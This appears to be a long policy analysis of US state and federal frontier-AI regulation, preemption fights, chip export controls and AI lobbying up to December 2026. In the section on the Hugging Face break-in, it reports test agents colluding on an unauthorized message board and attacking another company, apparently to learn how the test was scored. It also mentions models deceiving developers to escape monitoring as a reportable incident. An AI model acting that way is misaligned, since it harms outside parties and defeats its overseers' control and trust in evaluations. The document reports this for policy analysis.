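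Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, while trade groups objected to its liability provisions, its lack of settled audit standards and its effects on open-source developers. California had deleted a similar audit requirement, with a later starting date, nine months earlier. Specialists already favored outside audits before California dropped them, so expert opinion doesn't explain the difference. The companies may have decided that they could accept audits against their own standards. It may also have mattered that Pritzker had less to lose than Newsom if a leading developer threatened to leave, since none has its headquarters in Illinois.

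| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Final votes | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Senate 58–1 on the amendments | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 |
| Republicans in favor | 4 of 20 in the Assembly | At least 17 in the Senate | At least 32 in the House and 12 in the Senate |

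The New York total comes from AI Law Wiki (2026) and the Illinois totals from MeriTalk. The Republican figures for those states are minimums, which assume that every Democrat voted yes. Democrats hold 41 seats in New York's Senate, for example, so at least 17 of the 58 yes votes came from Republicans. The Illinois minimums come from the same subtraction, using 78 Democratic seats in the House and 40 in the Senate.

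Republicans were least supportive in California, whose law is the mildest of the three, so a stricter law doesn't always lose more Republican votes. California's Republicans may have been reacting to Wiener, to the memory of SB 1047, or to the importance of AI companies in the state's economy. By the time Illinois voted, two states had already regulated the same companies, which made it harder to argue that another law would drive them away.

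Lawyers disagree about whether the result is one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. A developer can use largely the same safety plan in all three states but has to track different deadlines and regulators, and New York's new office could add rules that the other two states don't have.

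### Utah's bill and the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in Utah's House in early 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. PYMNTS reported that penalties were capped at $1 million, as in California. Fiefia wrote the bill with advice from AI experts and child-safety groups. In his announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, he put support among Utah voters at 90%. That figure deserves some skepticism because it comes from the bill's sponsor, but a committee approved the bill unanimously.

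On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called HB 286 "an unfixable bill" that went against the administration's AI agenda. The one-sentence memo does not identify any provision as the problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo went to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, White House officials also urged Fiefia several times to drop the bill and said that no changes would make it acceptable.

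When the bill reached the House floor days later, Fiefia told the story of a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, also a Republican, then moved to "circle" the bill, which postpones it. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that it never got a final vote, and Fiefia withdrew it. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Governor Spencer Cox, another Republican, had publicly objected to the White House's interference.

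The timing makes White House pressure the most likely cause of the bill's failure, though Snider may have had other reasons. The bill had no recorded opposition in committee, which doesn't guarantee a majority of the House, and it failed without anyone having to vote against it. Utah's Republican legislators appear to have been more willing to regulate frontier developers than to defy a Republican president. This influence came from within the Republican Party rather than from competition with Democrats, who had almost nothing to do with the outcome.

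Fiefia's emphasis on children didn't save the bill either, even though Trump's executive order made an exception for child safety. Cabrera (2026) reported in *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* that separate Utah bills on companion chatbots and nonconsensual deepfakes continued to advance. The administration apparently objected to the duties on frontier developers, regardless of how the sponsor described them.

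Keith (2026) reported this month in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the 2027 session. Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits and how to avoid a conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the new version may be stricter than the one that failed. Fiefia also told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which seems to describe much of what his own bill covers. He may see a state law as a stopgap, since he doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive one within a year. If the bill passes while Trump still opposes it, that would suggest the president's influence over state legislators on AI has weakened.

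### Expert advice or the developers' consent

The sequence in California supports the view that experts shaped these laws. SB 53 gained requirements for safety plans and incident reports after the working group published its report, and the committee's analysis ties many of the bill's parts to passages in that report. But the largest developers were already publishing safety plans. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Anthropic made the same point in its letter. These requirements therefore can't show whose preferences shaped the bill.

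The informative cases are those in which experts and companies wanted different things. California's working group favored independent evaluation, but opponents of SB 53 disliked audits, and the audits were removed from the bill. The power to update definitions by regulation was also removed. In New York, the ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped after the industry lobbied the governor. These changes fit the view that states adopted what the largest developers could accept, much as chemical companies had power over the details of the ozone rules.

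That view is too simple in some respects. The industry didn't act as one group. Anthropic supported SB 53 while the main trade groups opposed it, and in Illinois the trade groups lost even though they represented many more companies. New York's governor had started from California's text, but legislators resisted and kept a reporting deadline one-fifth as long as California's. It's hard to find a major duty in the three laws that every large developer opposed, but the developers may have agreed only because they expected something stricter otherwise. SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 in this way, by making disclosure look moderate.

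Rivalry between the parties explains little of the three laws' content. Democrats could have passed all three without Republican votes, and the important bargaining was between Democratic legislators and governors. Party control may have had more effect on whether a law passed. The Utah committee's vote suggests that Republicans can support much the same duties, but Democratic legislators had no reason to fear a White House memo.

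### After the laws passed

New York amended its law before any developer had to comply with it, and neither the New York law nor the Illinois law can be enforced before January 2027. California's law is the only one of the three in force, and outsiders can see only part of how it works. Developers must publish their safety plans, but the law exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of internal models from public-records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must give the legislature summaries, which will not name the companies.

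The summaries may leave out incidents that most people would consider serious. A late amendment to SB 53 limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, the main ground for reporting is that the model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during evaluations designed to bring out such behavior does not count. The law might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by its agents, which began in a test environment. A broader definition would have given the state evidence about near misses, which the working group had wanted from incident reports.

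The Department of Technology must also begin making yearly recommendations on the law's definitions in January. It may propose replacing the computing threshold with one based on what models can do, but only the legislature can make the change. A federal statute could supersede that work. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have displaced state rules on model development for three years, while apparently borrowing from the same three state laws.

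## Federal rules since 2023 and which of them lasted

Since 2023, presidents and the Commerce Department have made nearly all the federal rules aimed at frontier AI, and Congress has voted on very few of them. The rules differ in what they require of developers, who had to approve them, and whether officials still enforce them. Most of those that lasted have required little.

### What outlived Biden's order

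President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president emergency powers over industry. The order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report the training to the government, along with their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. It didn't require them to publish any of this, and it gave officials no power to stop a release.

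In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. The Republican platform that year promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. The change in party control ended it, since the technical evidence did not change that day.

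A finished regulation might not have done much better. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required export licenses for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule but left it on the books until a new regulation rescinded it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule therefore had very little practical effect in the almost two years it was on the books.

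One technical detail of Biden's order, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, survived in California's law, the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsor is a Republican. Legislators may have reused the number because they respected the experts who chose it, but they also needed some number and this one was available.

The AI Safety Institute survived too, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick renamed it in 2025 and narrowed its mission, with more emphasis on American competitiveness and on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The industry has little reason to attack an office that tests models only with their developers' consent, and the office's work is useful to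 an administration worried about China.

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have established the center by statute and given it $300 million over three years. DLA Piper traces that part of the draft to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a modest bipartisan bill that has been before Congress in some form for years without passing.

### The 99–1 vote and the fight over preemption

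In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a Senate version of the ban that would have withheld federal money from states that enforced such laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the provision from the bill.

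Cruz voted with the 99, but two months later he said preemption was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The vote clearly didn't measure how many senators opposed preemption.

The Senate vote was an even weaker measure of support for a safety law. Senators could choose only between a budget bill with the moratorium and one without it. A senator might have voted to remove the moratorium because she wanted strict AI laws, because she thought Congress should leave states alone whatever they were regulating, or because she wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, a senator who liked it had no reason to defend it publicly. None of these positions implies support for audits of frontier developers. The House vote is just as hard to interpret, because most of the 215 members who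 voted for the bill were voting for Trump's tax cuts.

In December 2025 House Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill, but failed after a dispute within their party. Semafor's *Debatable* quotes Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, who wanted a national standard that would serve as "a floor" and let states go further. Trahan adopted a similar position a year later, so floor preemption has had support in both parties.

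Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025 put some states' broadband money at risk and created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. On July 1, 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to displace state laws, and no court has settled the question.

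Despite the pressure, New York, Illinois and Connecticut went ahead with AI laws, but Utah's bill stalled after the White House memo. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The lawsuits may have hastened that change, but Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it.

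Republicans can evidently defy the White House on this subject and keep their careers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia, the Utah bill's sponsor, unseated a state senator in a June 2026 primary with 69.5% of the vote. Local issues may have decided that race, so it is weak evidence that voters rewarded him for the bill. He was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter that month opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws.

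In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Congress had by then twice declined to preempt state rules without setting federal rules to replace them. The remaining option was a trade that would give the industry preemption and supporters of regulation federal safety duties.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

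Obernolte and Trahan offered that trade on June 4, 2026 in a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on research, fraud, education and jobs. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft's frontier rules as similar in scope to the three state laws, with a much expanded version of Illinois's audits.

Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. As a single bill, the draft might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The sponsors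 split it up and introduced the frontier rules separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Every six months | Yearly for large developers, plus a deeper review at least every six months for the very largest |
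| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| State rules displaced | Those on how developers build models | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Expiry | Audits, disclosure duties and preemption end after three years | None |

The July bill sets a low revenue threshold but a high spending threshold for its safety plans and yearly audits. A well-funded laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells much. California's main duties depend on revenue, so they would not apply to that laboratory, but the federal bill probably would.

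The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, would check developers against their own plans. The six-monthly review is more ambitious. A licensed private auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would judge whether the precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If B is the value of the benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would cause, one natural reading is that the developer passes if

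B > p × H.

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in harm. The developer would pass if the probability of catastrophe is below 5%. An auditor who estimates 1% would approve the precautions, and one who estimates 10% would reject them. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than that, so the result could depend heavily on which auditor a company hires. The test also lets a developer take greater risks with a more useful model.

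The bill gives auditors some reason to be strict. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's license if a model the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the pressure on auditors would depend mainly on the department's willingness to revoke licenses.

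That dependence on the executive branch could weaken the law without any repeal. A new Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Secretary, would write the rules and license the auditors. The six-monthly reviews would not begin until a year after the first license, so an official could postpone them indefinitely by never issuing one. The yearly audits have a fixed deadline and don't depend on licenses. State attorneys general could also sue developers for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would give some protection if a federal administration ignored the law. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take precedence over a state's.

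### What the bill would do to state laws

The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state rules for three years. The July bill preempts a narrower range of rules but has no expiry date. Critics still sometimes call the preemption a three-year freeze. Fiefia did so at a panel on December 1, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. A developer might reasonably prefer the July clause, since three years of relief would help little if the company expects states to start regulating again afterward.

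The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. But the bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether a duty already in force counts as new. Preemption would also take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. If the clause covers existing laws, California would have to stop enforcing its own planning duty up to a year before the federal one began.

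The clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, so states could apparently keep protecting them. Nor does it directly mention a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the strictest duty in SB 1047. Courts might still find that such a ban conflicts with the federal law, but the clause's wording displaces state disclosure rules more clearly than it displaces a ban.

Trahan's outline of November 19 would let more protective state laws stand, but it is unclear how a court would decide which laws are more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but its law might be stronger on some other point. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two laws duty by duty or as a whole. The outline appeared without full legislative text, and Obernolte had not accepted the change by the beginning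 of December.

Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that companies wanted a harmonized national approach and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. A federal law as strict as the strictest state law might satisfy both for a while, because states would have little to add, but the two would still disagree once a state wanted to go further.

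### December 2026

Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees, both on July 23. The House had not voted on the bill by December 5, and the debate was already about Trahan's version for the next Congress.

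Congress has passed other legislation related to AI. On December 3 Trump signed a law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). The law requires new data centers to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. Its sponsors included Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, and Trump praised the bill as bipartisan, although some Democrats called it a rollback of environmental protection.

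The permitting law gave the White House faster construction and worried voters some protection from higher electricity bills. In a frontier safety law, preemption is the most obvious thing to offer a Republican president in exchange for new duties on developers. Trahan's floor would remove most of preemption's value, so she may need to offer something else.

### Early access, withdrawn models and a break-in

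The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's reporting requirement, moved back toward oversight in June 2026. The same week that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order described this framework as voluntary and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

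On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, described the result as a licensing system in practice. That description seems fair, because a company is unlikely to refuse a voluntary request from a department that has just taken a competitor's products off the market. Biden's order had never stopped a release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what standard developers have to meet.

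The FRONTIER Act would both authorize and limit this kind of action. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", usually for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. The Secretary would have to give reasons, notify Congress within three days, and hold a hearing if the developer asked for one in time. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds. An administration could still cite other grounds, such as ordinary export control. Even so, a developer that disliked the bill's audits might value its protection against a sudden order with no clear procedure.

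Expert advice would have a limited role in these decisions. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule that official, and could issue the first, temporary order before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. A real emergency may leave no time for an assessment, but this arrangement also means that a political appointee would make the bill's most consequential judgment.

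In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

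The FRONTIER Act would have been more likely than California's law to require a report of the break-in. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. It doesn't define the phrase, so OpenAI might have argued that agents acting inside a test never left its control. That argument would have been hard to make after the agents had attacked another company.

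The June draft of the bill already included its main contents, which were audits, safety plans and incident reports, so the break-in can't explain them. The break-in did add to the pressure on Congress to act. On September 16, Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. But congressional leaders were still reluctant to hold a vote, and no frontier safety bill reached the floor that month.

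In November a group of House members formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members and plans to investigate the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Members could then get technical advice soon after an incident, when they are most likely to want it. But a caucus is a voluntary association and cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. A select committee might have more authority. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

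### Party, expertise or security

Party control accounts well for Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order but poorly for his June 2026 order. Republicans controlled Congress throughout, and the Democrats' victory came five months after the June order. Trump might have been trying to protect Republicans from voters' anger about AI before the midterms, but then he would probably have advertised strict safety rules instead of asking for confidential access and keeping the details private.

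Expert agreement does not explain the timing well. Specialists in AI governance had overwhelmingly favored outside audits and pre-release testing since at least 2023, yet the administration spent its first year opposing such rules. Experts may have influenced the content once officials wanted to act. The audits in the June draft resemble what specialists had recommended, although the sponsors could also have taken them directly from Illinois.

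Security is the explanation that best fits the June shift. IAPP describes the order as a turn toward oversight of models with both civilian and military uses, at least where national security is concerned, and the Commerce Department then used a security power against Anthropic. As models became more capable, officials had a reason to worry even if they didn't accept the broader case for regulation. Technical staff may well have told them what the models could do, so expertise and security are not fully separate explanations. The public evidence doesn't show who persuaded the president.

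Trahan's rewrite has a different pattern. It came about two weeks after the election, and a party with a large new majority would be expected to demand the change to preemption. Her plans for more incident reporting and for audits of recursive self-improvement could reflect the events of the summer. A bipartisan bill could have included those duties, whereas Obernolte's support in July had come with much broader preemption. Party competition therefore explains the fate of state laws more clearly than it explains the safety duties.

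### Chips: united against China, and sometimes against the White House

Congress divides differently over advanced AI chips. Many members of both parties want to keep them out of China, even when a Republican president and Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, disagree. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped the measure from that year's defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

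The same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Most Republicans stayed quiet, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

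Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter later testified, on December 2, that the department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese buyers for comments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports a House committee's summary of this testimony and adds that it is unclear whether the department adopted any of the companies' changes. The episode resembles regulatory capture more closely than anything in the history of frontier safety rules does.

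Support for the controls strengthened in November after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged a relationship with a former executive of a large Nvidia customer whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that suspicion, and China denies it. On November 19 a new Commerce Department rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips through data centers abroad. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, gave the last approval needed to add three chip bills to the defense package:

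- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators softened it so that foreign companies could still service restricted machines with US permission.

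None of the three is law yet. The House passed its own version of the defense bill by only 216–212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the chip measures have a much better chance than a stand-alone AI bill would.

Chip controls avoid some of the disputes that divide Congress over frontier safety. Export policy belongs to the federal government, so there are no state export laws to preempt. Members also don't have to agree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, since a senator who sees AI mostly as a source of economic power and one who fears losing control of it can both want China to have fewer chips. The costs fall mainly on companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, while American AI developers might find chips easier to buy.

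Still, rivalry with China was as strong in December 2025, when Nvidia won, as a year later, so it didn't defeat the industry by itself. The scandal made Nvidia's arguments harder to defend in public, much as Culpepper's theory would predict, and the election gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over. Banks and his allies also had bills ready when both happened. Supporters of frontier safety rules had a bill ready after the Hugging Face break-in, but its treatment of the states was still in dispute.

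### The measures and their fate

The table shows where each measure stood on December 5, 2026.

| Measure | What it does, or would do | Whose consent it needs | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Makes frontier developers report training and safety tests | President | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Tests models by agreement with developers | Commerce Department | Survives under a new name and mission |
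| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Requires licenses to export advanced chips and some model weights | Commerce Department | Not enforced, then rescinded November 2026 |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Blocks most state AI laws | Congress and president | Passed the House in a budget bill; Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Preemption in the defense bill, 2025 | Blocks state AI rules | Congress and president | Dropped |
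| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Gives American chip buyers priority | Congress and president | Dropped from the defense bill |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Challenges state laws and withholds some federal money | President | In force, but can't repeal state laws |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a national standard | Congress and president | Not enacted |
| Order on early access, June 2026 | Asks developers to share models before release | President | In force, voluntary in form |
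| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Forced two models off the market | Commerce Department | Models restored after 19 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Requires safety plans, audits and incident reports, and displaces some state rules | Congress and president | In committee; lapses January 3 |
| Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Limits Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | Commerce Department | In force |
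| Three chip bills, December 2026 | Restrict and track exports of chips and equipment | Congress and president | Cleared for the defense bill, awaiting final votes |
| Permitting law, December 2026 | Makes new data centers plan for their power costs | Congress and president | Signed December 3 |

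## Industry lobbying, donors and the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors try to influence rules mainly by lobbying officials, paying for election campaigns, and supplying technical knowledge that governments lack. Disclosure laws cover much of the lobbying and campaign spending but hardly any of the technical advice, so campaign money may get more attention than its influence deserves.

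### What lobbying disclosures show

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports from their filings that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), puts the total at about $7.5 million.

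Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a tax-law definition of lobbying while the other two companies use the one in the lobbying statute. That makes the companies' figures hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately, which the companies' own totals should already include. By POGO's count, the three companies spent 23% more on lobbying than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

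Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and it has outspent OpenAI in every quarter so far in 2026. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). But Meta had spent almost as much a year earlier, and its lobbyists also work on taxes, privacy and content moderation.

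Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He is right that companies spend far more on lobbying than safety groups could, but they don't all oppose regulation. Anthropic has backed stricter rules than most of the industry.

A federal disclosure lists the subjects a company lobbied on and the offices it contacted. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, the disclosure doesn't show whether the company supported each provision or got what it wanted. For example, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. This protection could let developers warn each other about dangerous behavior in their models, but if Congress wrote it loosely, it could also help them coordinate on matters unrelated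 to safety. The filing doesn't show which version OpenAI asked for.

Federal filings also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed all the American frontier safety laws so far. Higher spending isn't evidence of greater influence, because companies lobby more when they expect new rules. The third quarter included the Hugging Face break-in and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, so the threat of regulation probably caused some of the spending.

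### Influence through expertise

For the research organization RAND's study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. The table shows the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

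| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies press officials for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Industry money affects what researchers study or say | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials learn about their products | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
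| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

Campaign money is not among the six channels, but the interviews took place before the large AI super PACs existed. The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Seventeen experts are too few to represent the field. Still, most of these channels work mainly by affecting what officials know and whom they respect, and lobbying reports would miss much of that.

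It is hard to prevent frontier AI developers from controlling what regulators learn about their models. A developer knows things about an unreleased model that no outsider can know, and the Commerce Department's testing center works with developers only by agreement. Governments had the same problem when they regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, because they relied on chemical producers to tell them which substitutes were feasible.

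Supporters of regulation also supply expertise. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, was funding AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. This is one way Haas expected epistemic communities to gain influence, but critics described it as capture. It is hard to tell from outside which description fits, because either way an official with little technical background takes advice from someone paid by an organization with a view on regulation. Wei and colleagues recommended building more expertise inside government and giving AI researchers independent funding, which would reduce dependence on either side.

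### Two networks and a few donors

Two super PAC networks did most of the AI-related campaign spending in 2026. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards.

Four people gave nearly all the money that Leading the Future's main committee has disclosed. The committee had taken in $75.98 million by October 14, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. NOTUS (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The four gifts total $75 million. They came from OpenAI's president, his wife and two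 of the company's investors, not from the company, although people often describe the network as OpenAI's.

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the filings NOTUS described show only about $51 million in outside donations to its three super PACs. The rest was presumably pledges or money for its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Nonprofits can run advertisements that criticize a candidate's record on AI with very little disclosure, provided they avoid phrases such as "vote against". The super PACs' spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding by The Intercept that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, an arrangement that a watchdog group alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

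Public First is no more open about its donors, since its nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't disclose them. Anthropic announced its own gifts, which came to $40 million by July 2026, and barred the nonprofit from using them on elections. Public First Action still gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's restriction means the nonprofit has to find its election money elsewhere, but a gift that pays for public education can free other donations for campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

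| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state laws | A national framework should override them | Keep them unless Congress passes comprehensive rules |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, for purposes other than elections |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
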